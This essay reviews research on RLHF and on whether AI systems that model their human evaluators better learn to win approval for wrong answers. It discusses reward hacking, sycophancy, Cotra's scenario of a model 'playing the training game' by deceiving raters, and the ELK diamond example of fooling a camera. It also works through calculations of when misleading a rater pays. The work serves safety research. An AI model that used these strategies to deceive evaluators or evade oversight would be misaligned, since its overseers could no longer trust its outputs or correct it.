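# Why a more accurate model of a human evaluator can make approval-seeking AI more dangerous

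## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise a good output, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but cannot write a formula for one. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the language models trained this way.

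The system is rewarded for human approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. It can raise its reward by giving better answers or by giving answers that only look better to whoever judges them. Some AI safety researchers argue that the second approach becomes more rewarding as the system gets better at predicting what its judge will accept. The opposing argument is that a system that understands people better is also better able to work out what they want and do it. Weighing these arguments requires knowing how the training works and where mistaken judgements can enter it.

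### From judgements to a trained model

The standard version of the method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained simulated robots and players of Atari games without giving them access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to give each clip a number *r* such that the numbers accounted for the choices under this rule:

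P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the reward model gives two clips equal scores, it predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. If one clip scores a point higher, it predicts that people will choose that clip about 73% of the time. Chess ratings use a similar idea. The model in training, called the policy (a rule that turns inputs into outputs), learned from the reward model's scores instead of directly from human judgments. This made the method practical because it needed little human feedback. Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

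Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings to give a higher number to the answer that people liked better. In the last step the policy wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, with no person reading them. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards whatever had scored well. The reward for an answer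 *y* to a prompt *x* also contained a deduction:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the deduction. Averaged over many answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The deduction keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned from.

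The method worked well. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The InstructGPT models were also more accurate. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anyone who argues that approval is a dangerous target has to account for this evidence that approval and correctness can rise together.

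*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward models. It also notes that another language model may do the judging, which is cheaper but can pass on that model's biases. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check often replaces an opinion. Here, "evaluator" means the person, model or program whose judgement of an output supplies the training signal.

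### Correctness, judgement and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards for an output, which can disagree. The first is correctness, as experts without a time limit would establish it. The second, the human reward, is the verdict of one evaluator who has a few minutes. The third, the training reward, is the score from a reward model that automatically imitates that verdict, and it is the only one used to train the policy.

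A reward model's score differs from human judgement because the model was trained on a limited sample of people's choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. The contractors themselves agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The more serious problem tends to be bias in particular directions rather than low average accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues looked at edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. A policy can gain reward from such a bias by padding its summaries.

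This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers usually call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving, or at the expense of, what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats both wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with people to please them) as forms of reward hacking.

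Gao and colleagues measured how the effect develops. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a large reward model play the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing. The gold score rose for a while and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of drawing *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve

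gold score = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given reward model (this β has nothing to do with the one in the reward above). The curve peaks at d = α/2β, after which every further gain in the measured score costs real quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given set of human comparisons can support. In their model the safe amount grows with only the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data buys a small fixed allowance.

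A reward model can pass its tests before it is used in training and still fail in this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a generator has three possible answers to a prompt. Two of them appear 49% of the time each, with acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. The third appears only 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature earns it the highest score. Someone checking the reward model would rarely see this answer, but training then makes the generator more likely to produce it.

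The experiment by Gao and colleagues treats the gold model's verdict as the truth, so it can show a reward model drifting away from its evaluator but not an evaluator who is wrong. The standard illustration of a wrong evaluator is a simulated robot hand, retold in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024). Human feedback was supposed to teach the hand to grab a ball. Instead, the policy learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it. A flawless reward model would have made no difference, because the supervisors were watching a flat image and could not see depth.

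Even an evaluator who has everything needed to judge an output can miss its faults. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Clear instructions and feedback can fix part of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. They gave their own labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and these labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

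The two kinds of divergence need different remedies. Training on more comparisons brings the reward model's score closer to the evaluator's judgement, including where that judgement is mistaken. Combining several reward models has a similar limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious averaging substantially reduced over-optimisation, but some failures remained because all the models shared them. Reward models that learned from the same people will presumably also share those people's errors.

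The policy need not intend any of this. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the claw ended up in front of the camera because movements in that direction had scored well. A policy can come to fit its judge's blind spots without representing the judge. "Approval-seeking AI" therefore means a system whose behaviour has been shaped, or is driven, by obtaining approval, whether or not the system represents approval as a goal.

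### Where a model of the evaluator can sit

An evaluator model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict how the evaluator will judge an output. It does not have to be a separate component, although the reward model is one, and its only function is to predict approval.

The policy's own weights can also contain a model of the evaluator. Before RLHF begins, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a lot about what people find convincing. RLHF adds information about what one group of evaluators prefers. Ngo and colleagues count knowledge of how supervisors will respond as part of "situational awareness", a model's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing actions. They point out that a policy needs some of this knowledge to follow requests well. Researchers disagree about whether training leads such a policy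 to report what it takes to be true or to say what the evaluator would accept.

Developers can also build a model of the evaluator into the procedure that interprets the feedback. Christiano and colleagues used a very simple one, assuming a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, because people occasionally slip even when the better clip is obvious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly describes RLHF as recovering a hidden utility function from noisy human choices. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but a consistent error, such as a preference for a confident tone, does not, and the procedure can correct for it only if somebody has described it. Casper and colleagues list proposals for correcting known human biases and for accounting for each evaluator's expertise or confidence.

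Knowledge about an evaluator has different effects depending on whether it is in the interpreting procedure, the reward model, or the policy. Suppose an evaluator never checks citations. The interpreting procedure can use that fact to give less weight to the evaluator's approval of answers that rely on citations. A reward model that has absorbed it gives a high score to any answer with citations, real or invented, and a policy that has learned it can earn that score by inventing citations.

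### Measuring the gap

The harm that concerns this dispute is an output that is wrong and wins approval anyway. If *c* is the policy's accuracy (the share of its outputs that are correct) and *f* is the evaluator's false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct), then the share of all outputs that are wrong yet approved is

gap = (1 − c) × f

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the same quantity in a setting where the evaluator is an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. The check accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The reward is therefore the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted, and it doesn't show how the total divides between the two. The paper proves that training raises reward while lowering correctness whenever accepted answers shift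 towards errors by enough to outweigh the gain from more answers being accepted. This condition can hold during only part of training.

More troublingly, Moya and colleagues show that, with the check's verdicts fixed, the complete record of a training run (every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient) looks statistically the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. No monitor that reads only this record can tell the two situations apart. Doing so requires outside evidence, such as an independent audit of some accepted answers. Unlike their automatic check, people also reject correct work, but this result requires only that the verdicts are the sole feedback about correctness, so it should hold for human evaluators too.

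The following example shows how the two factors trade off. The figures are invented, but the rise in the false positive rate is close to one that Wen and colleagues measured. For simplicity, the evaluator approves every correct output.

| Constructed case | Accuracy | False positive rate | Gap | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Errors become more convincing | 50% | 65% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
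| Accuracy rises enough to compensate | about 69% | 65% | 20% | about 89% |
| Evaluator accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Between the starting point and the next row, approval rises by 12.5 percentage points although the policy is no more accurate, so a developer who watched only approval would record an improvement. With the false positive rate at 65%, accuracy has to reach about 69% to bring the gap back to 20%, because 65% of the 31% of outputs that are wrong is about 20% of all outputs. In general, the gap shrinks only when the error rate falls by a larger factor than the false positive rate rises. The gap can never be larger than the error rate, because the false positive rate cannot exceed 100%. A policy with 80% accuracy therefore has a gap of at most 20%, even if the evaluator accepts everything.

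The false positive rate counts a wrong date and a dangerous dosage alike. It also depends on which errors remain. If a policy stops making obvious mistakes but keeps making obscure ones, the rate rises even though no single output has become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Better knowledge of people can change both a policy's error rate and the evaluator's false positive rate. It can help the policy interpret requests more accurately, and so answer correctly more often, but also present wrong answers in a form the evaluator will approve. The dispute is therefore about which rate changes faster as the policy models people better.

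## The case that modelling the evaluator better widens the gap

In 2019, before developers used RLHF to build chatbots, AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar, of DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned that their field was relying heavily on systems that model people. *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Almost all the practical work on making AGI safe involved learning from what people say, do or approve of, and Kumar and Garrabrant thought this could make the resulting systems harder to check.

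Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from the procedures used to evaluate them. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, which they may not fully know. The procedures are stand-ins, such as whether someone approves of an outcome, or whether it looks good to them when they have limited information and little time to think. A system that learns from human judgements learns about the procedures. Their example is a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no verdicts on descriptions of outcomes. Making this model more accurate improves its predictions of approval, including approval that people would withdraw if they knew more. This is another case of Goodhart's law, because human approval stops working as a measure once a system optimises for it.

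### Losing the independent audit

Suppose developers have an AGI and want it to design the public transport network of a new city. They aren't certain it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then on data from stranger invented cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and metrics to support it. The developers now have to decide whether to use the AGI for the real city.

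Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the system had produced it without modelling people. Such a system knows about transport but little about its reviewers, so if they like its design, the most likely explanation is that the design is good. A system that also models the reviewers will produce designs that suit the city in some ways and the reviewers in others. Where these aims conflict, the reviewers have to worry that the system favoured approval, because their own judgement is the only test the design has passed.

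A short calculation shows how much this matters. If the reviewers approve every good design and a share *f* of the bad ones (the false positive rate), then

odds that an approved design is good = odds before the review / *f*

Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and the reviewers accept all of the good ones. If they also accept 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 91% chance of being good. If they accept half of the bad ones, the chance falls to 67%. If they accept all of them, it is 50%, the same as before the review. These figures are invented, but they show that a review can become worthless even if the reviewers stay just as careful, because the system can get better at producing bad designs that these particular reviewers accept.

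Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. When a system models people, its outputs share more information with the human judgement that will audit them. That doesn't by itself show a problem, because a perfect designer and perfect reviewers would also agree. The worry is whatever the system knows about the reviewers' verdicts beyond what follows from the quality of the design. Garrabrant said in 2021 that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual test, and that the concept he needed might not exist yet.

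The essay compares an audit by human judgement to an exam, and a human model to a collection of past papers. Exam scores show fairly well what students know if they have learned the material. But if they study past papers instead, their scores show how good they are at passing exams, and higher scores become a less reliable sign of knowledge.

Even building a system without a human model would not make the audit fully independent. Developers who spot a flawed design will try to fix the system and run it again, and over many rounds they will tend to keep versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimisation and consider it weaker than optimisation during training, which happens far more often. InstructGPT's reward model scored answers to tens of thousands of prompts, but no team could rebuild and audit a whole system that many times.

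People don't want their advisers to fool them, and a system that had learned this preference along with their others would avoid misleading its reviewers, even where it could. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that developers should rely on having captured this preference correctly. If the system lacks this preference, they expect it to fool people to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

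They also worry about mistakes in building the system. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. To manipulate people, a system has to predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, and a good psychological model already contains much of this information. A bug is therefore more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about people. As a toy example, they imagine a programmer getting the sign of the objective wrong. A system meant to solve puzzles would then pursue the opposite of solving them, while a system whose objective encoded human preferences would pursue what people least want.

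### Why reward would favour misleading answers

Kumar and Garrabrant treat manipulation as something a flawed design might lead to. Three years later, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that training could lead to manipulation even when everything works as designed. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single large model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for performing well on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward coming from human ratings.

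Cotra assumes that this method can produce a system capable of frontier research, and that Magma keeps making its models more powerful while taking only the obvious precautions against an AI takeover. She is exploring what would happen if companies behaved this way, without claiming that they will.

Alex would learn a lot about its raters, because much of its reward depends on them. Their ratings contain information about what they look for, what they don't understand and how they are biased. Cotra compares Alex to a university student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay marks. The raters would also want Alex to understand its own position as a machine learning model. Magma would want Alex to do machine learning research, which involves designing training procedures much like those used to train Alex.

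This knowledge would be useful whenever the raters are wrong. If Alex knows that a widely held belief is false, it gets a better rating by agreeing with it anyway. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would get a poor rating for reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex might also raise its rating without an outright lie, by seeming more hardworking than it is, or by favouring a supply chain's everyday efficiency, which raters can see, over its resilience to rare shortages, which they tend to underrate. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", which means making behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge and knowingly disregarding what they want when that earns more reward.

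Raters will sometimes catch a misleading answer and penalise it, which is why the accuracy of the evaluator model matters. If *q* is the chance that the answer gets past the rater, *G* the extra reward when it does and *L* the loss when it doesn't, then misleading the rater pays when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

Suppose a policy gains 1 point for misleading a rater and loses 4 if it is caught, so that misleading is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. Half of the raters would miss a certain false claim and half would catch it. A policy that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of success, so it does better by being honest. With the same raters, a policy that can tell them apart makes the claim only to those who will miss it. It gains half a point per question on average and never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty from 4 points to 40 would make no difference to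 it.

A policy that plays the training game well can still be honest wherever honesty earns the most reward. Cotra's central claim is that consistent honesty can at best earn as much as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which the system could realise that misleading people would earn more. Even then, the rewards would be equal, so they would not lead training to favour honesty. Cotra adds that the problem should get worse as models improve. Many safety failures become rarer as a model gets better at applying what it has learned to new situations, but here what it has learned is a successful strategy for earning reward.

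In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers improving the evaluation by having Alex answer questions from people who think the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round rate the answers for honesty. A longer version has twelve-year-olds judging how honestly Alex treats nine-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds judging how it treats twelve-year-olds, and so on. This would discourage Alex from telling people whatever they want to hear. But the series has to end with the best-informed raters the company can find. A system that understands the scheme could behave as if those raters were always judging it, and it would still be rewarded for exploiting errors they share.

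Using a wider variety of raters has a similar limit. Cotra accepts that some of their biases would cancel out, and that a system unsure who was judging it might mislead less often, but flattery works on nearly everyone. A system that faces many kinds of rater also has more reason to practise identifying which kind is judging it.

She is more optimistic about requiring the system to justify its answers in fields where a proof or demonstration is easy to produce and decisive, such as mathematics and parts of physics. In economics or public policy, raters would have to judge softer arguments, and the most persuasive argument isn't always the most correct. Her case for a wide gap is therefore much stronger in fields like economics than in mathematics.

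Cotra describes her scenario as simplified and writes that she isn't confident even in its narrow conclusion. Her argument shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but training may not find that behaviour. She thinks researchers could rely on this only if they knew in advance how training would fall short. She would find it reassuring if they could repeatedly and correctly predict, for example, that a model that can recognise red and is rewarded for approaching red objects will nevertheless learn to approach purple ones.

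### Why the errors would be predictable

Cotra's argument requires that the system can predict raters' mistakes. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings will do best if it learns these errors too.

Suppose raters mark answers to factual questions and share mistaken beliefs about some of them. A system could predict their marks by working out what is true or by working out what the raters believe. Both approaches give the same predictions where the raters are right, but only the second predicts their marks correctly where they are mistaken, so a demand for greater accuracy favours it. When training then looks for outputs with the highest predicted ratings, it will find some that score well because of the raters' mistakes.

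Elsewhere on MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct goals. Feedback from an evaluator is lopsided in a similar way. A policy loses reward whenever it mispredicts what its evaluator will accept, so training improves its model of the evaluator. But training doesn't correct a wrong answer that wins approval, because the evaluator hasn't noticed the error.

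Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently powerful system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. This conclusion requires much stronger assumptions about the system's abilities than the point about predictable errors, which also applies to a modest system with a fallible evaluator. However, that point doesn't show how large the errors are or how often they matter.

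### What the argument needs

The predictability of an evaluator's errors matters more than her average accuracy. Suppose two evaluators each accept 10% of a policy's wrong answers. One errs at random, so her false positive rate stays at 10% however well the policy models her. The other never checks citations and accepts any wrong answer that includes one, as 10% currently do. Once the policy learns this, it can raise her rate to 100% by adding a citation to every wrong answer. A developer who tested both evaluators before training would have found them equally reliable.

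Knowledge of the evaluator widens the gap only when the system is also under some pressure to win approval. A system may be able to predict exactly what would fool a reviewer, but it has no reason to use that ability if neither its training nor its developers reward approval. Pressure alone can still produce false successes, as the simulated robot hand showed, but a model of the evaluator makes them easier to find because the system can work out what the evaluator will accept rather than discovering it by chance.

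The argument also requires misleading outputs to be easier to find than correct ones, at least on some tasks. If a system can solve a problem easily, the correct answer is usually the easiest way to get approval. But if it can't find the correct answer, or would lose approval by giving it, a convincing wrong answer may earn the most approval. So the danger is greatest on tasks that are hard for the system to do and hard for the evaluator to check. More capable systems will solve some problems that earlier ones couldn't, but people are also likely to give them harder problems.

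Cotra's argument requires only a few situations in which misleading the evaluator increases reward, because a few are enough for the training game to get more reward than honesty. But so few may produce only a small gap. The gap widens as the system improves only if the false positive rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls, and neither her argument nor Kumar and Garrabrant's shows that it will. They do show that, at a given level of accuracy, a policy rewarded for approval can use better knowledge of its evaluator's mistakes to win more approval for wrong answers.

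### Building systems that know little about people

As a remedy, Kumar and Garrabrant propose more research into powerful systems that model people little or not at all. They suggest that a system trained in a virtual world generated by a computer program would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers would also need ways to make such a system safe without teaching it about people. They mention secure containment, formal task specifications, and measures of how much a system disturbs its surroundings. Some techniques designed for human feedback might also work if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead.

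They acknowledge the difficulties of working without human preferences, which are a rich source of information about which behaviour is useful. Without them, somebody has to specify every task precisely without referring to people, and such specifications usually leave out something that matters. Even if a system could prove any theorem, or manufacture objects atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use that ability to create a future they want.

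It may also be impossible to keep all information about people out of a system. A system can hardly design a transport network without knowing something about its passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who wrote them. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks, in which case developers who avoid it will fall behind. Yudkowsky raises a related objection to safe but limited systems in general, that building one doesn't stop another developer from building a dangerous one.

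Kumar and Garrabrant don't present their case as decisive. They conclude that developers should model people very well if modelling them is a good idea and avoid it altogether if it is a bad one, so developers should choose near the start of a project. A half-accurate model could combine the disadvantages of both approaches, since it might be accurate enough for an AI to exploit people's mistakes but too inaccurate to capture what they want.

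### Whether overseers could tell the difference

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was sceptical of it. By then Garrabrant thought the essay had left out his strongest reason, which was that overseers who examined a system's internal workings could not tell modelling people from manipulating them. This had replaced his earlier main concern, that a system that models people might drift into manipulating them.

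He thought that, with perhaps twenty years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a very capable system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons. If a system's task doesn't require thinking about people, overseers can treat any such thinking as a warning sign. Once they permit some of it, they have to judge its purpose, which is hard because a system needs much the same knowledge to explain something clearly as to mislead someone about it.

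Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder when a task comes close to manipulation, but he was much more hopeful. He suggested that overseers could search a network for internal signs of deception or test what the system would have done in other circumstances. He also thought, with many caveats, that training would usually produce the intended behaviour.

His main objection was that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A system trained to do physics with human feedback will mostly learn physics, while one that does sales or marketing has to learn about people no matter who or what scores it. If he is right, human approval is a less dangerous training signal for technical work than Kumar and Garrabrant suggested, and replacing it would do little to reduce the danger in work that is about people.

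Garrabrant replied that the method of oversight matters too. Many proposals have people judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes. One example is iterated amplification, in which people with AI helpers train successively more capable systems. Judging reasoning reveals much more about how people think than marking a final answer. Shah agreed, and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He suggested, using rough numbers he admitted to making up, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, and a marketing system only 1% more.

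Checking a system's reasoning can catch it reaching approved conclusions by bad means, but it also teaches the system how its overseers think. Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding such feedback is risky too, because a system that discovers how to reason without human guidance may do so in ways that people find alien and hard to understand. He was unsure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both.

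Shah thought that a scientific system without human models would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more capable than people, because it could hardly deceive people without a model of them. He feared it more at much higher levels of capability. A system with its own goals would have reasons to learn about the people around it, and might do so quickly, without ever having learned to help them. He also doubted that developers could make the approach work. He guessed off the cuff that the plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant didn't expect his alternative to succeed either, but was pessimistic enough about the other plans to think it worth exploring.

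### After pretraining on human text

Language models already contain a lot of knowledge about people before any evaluator judges their answers, so developers can't fully apply the remedy to them. Removing the relevant knowledge afterwards would be difficult because it is spread through the arguments, reviews and apologies in the training data, as well as books on persuasion and psychology. Cotra expects that hiding everything a highly capable model could use to work out its situation and its raters' psychology would greatly reduce the model's economic value.

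A chatbot's overseers also can't use Garrabrant's simple warning sign and treat every thought about people as suspicious, because the chatbot has to model the person asking in order to understand the question. They have to tell helpful modelling from manipulative modelling, a harder problem on which Garrabrant and Shah disagreed.

Parts of the proposal still apply to other systems and to particular uses. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a system that does excellent scientific work without human models. He also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever the training method. Language models can get part of the benefit from training on mathematics and programming tasks that are checked automatically. The model still knows as much about people as before and can exploit errors in the checks, but this training doesn't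 reward it for using its knowledge of people on an evaluator.

The audit argument also suggests a precaution for work that only people can judge. Developers could keep some auditors outside the training process, so that neither the policy nor any reward model is trained on their verdicts. The policy would still model what people in general find convincing, and the auditors would probably share many of the original evaluators' blind spots. But the auditors could catch outputs that exploit mistakes peculiar to the original evaluators. The protection would weaken with use, because each time developers changed the system in response to an audit, they would be selecting for a version that these auditors approve.

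## Whether training favours honest answers or predictions of the evaluator

Cotra's argument leaves open which policy training will produce, and two policies can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Paul Christiano described such a pair in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He was the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and had since founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety.

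Christiano imagines a system that learns to do a job, such as making money for its owner, and also to answer questions about the world. If it buys shares because it expects a merger, the owner would want to know about the merger. The simplest way to teach it to answer questions is to collect ones that people can answer reliably and train it to give the same answers. The owner then hopes that it will also answer honestly when the questions are too hard for people.

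A system following what Christiano calls the intended policy answers every question as honestly and as well as it can. A system following the instrumental policy gives whatever answer scores well on the measure used in training. One way to do this is to predict what a person would say. When people can answer the question, that prediction is usually also the honest answer. The two policies give different answers to questions that people get wrong, where the owner most needs the system's knowledge.

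Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, people make predictable mistakes in the training answers, and a policy that reproduces those mistakes fits the answers better than an honest policy would. Second, a system that already predicts people as part of its task can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas it may have to learn from scratch how to put its own knowledge into words.

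### How mistakes in the labels favour prediction

Suppose an evaluator mislabels 5% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. A perfectly honest and accurate policy matches 95% of her labels. A policy that predicts her labels fits the training data better if it matches more than 95% of them.

A policy can fit the evaluator's labels better than an honest policy only if some of her mistakes are predictable. Suppose 500 of her 10,000 labels are wrong. If she made all these mistakes at random, the truth would still be the best guess for every label. But suppose 400 of them come from one habit, such as accepting any claim that has a citation. A policy that has learned this habit, and otherwise answers correctly, matches 99% of the labels, although only 96% of its answers are true. It fits the labels better than the honest policy, which matches 95%, because it has a better model of the evaluator.

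Developers can raise the threshold by keeping only the labels the evaluator is confident about. For example, she might be unsure about 4,000 of the questions, including 440 that she labelled incorrectly.

| Constructed example | All labels | Confident labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong labels | 500 | 60 |
| Wrong labels due to the habit | 400 | 45 |
| Labels the honest policy matches (the threshold) | 95% | 99% |
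| Labels matched by a policy that has learned the habit | 99% | 99.75% |

Filtering cuts the advantage of learning the habit from 4 percentage points to 0.75. A cruder predictor that matched 97% of the labels in both sets would beat the honest policy on the full set but lose to it on the filtered set. But filtering doesn't remove the evaluator's confident mistakes, and a policy with a good enough model of her still gains by copying them.

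The example assumes that the honest policy knows every answer. If it got 3% of them wrong, independently of the evaluator's mistakes, it would match only about 92% of the labels in the full set, and a predictor would need to match fewer labels to fit better. The example also assumes that only fit matters. Neural networks learn some solutions more easily than others, so training could favour an honest policy with a slightly worse fit if it were simpler. If predicting the evaluator is simpler, training might produce a predictor even when the labels contain no mistakes.

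Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider label errors more manageable than their main concern, which is that a system could learn to predict people even from flawless labels. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach a system to report honestly, they argue, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the training set will then usually contain no errors. They warn, however, that honest reporting may take far more examples to learn in the hardest cases. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. A second AI could point out how the person might be mistaken, and developers could recheck the few labels that most influence the result.

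### A diamond that only looks safe

The report's central example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many moving parts that its owner doesn't know how to operate. A component called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

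Some of those actions protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks equally good either way, but the predictor must have represented the swap or the screen somehow to predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such facts when people can't see them for themselves.

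Developers could add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases that people fully understand, perhaps with a weak AI running the vault, whose attempts at tampering are easy to spot. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would pass this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

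| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training set can contain the safe diamond and the open theft, but not the convincing screen with a correct label, because the screen would fool the person supplying the label. Both reporters therefore make no errors in training, and the labels don't favour either one. If training produces the human simulator, asking it about the diamond adds no protection, because the AI still has an incentive to tamper with the camera whenever this would fool a person.

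The problem extends beyond vaults. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. They also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain circumstances. The theorem doesn't rule out that training usually produces honest agents.

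### Labels from better-informed people

ARC studies the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible case, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a reporter that knowingly gives a wrong answer. Christiano and his co-authors chose this demanding standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it may still work most of the time.

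In one of the builder's proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer watching the video, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. The direct translator gets this case right, while a reporter that gives the answer it expects from the observer gets it wrong.

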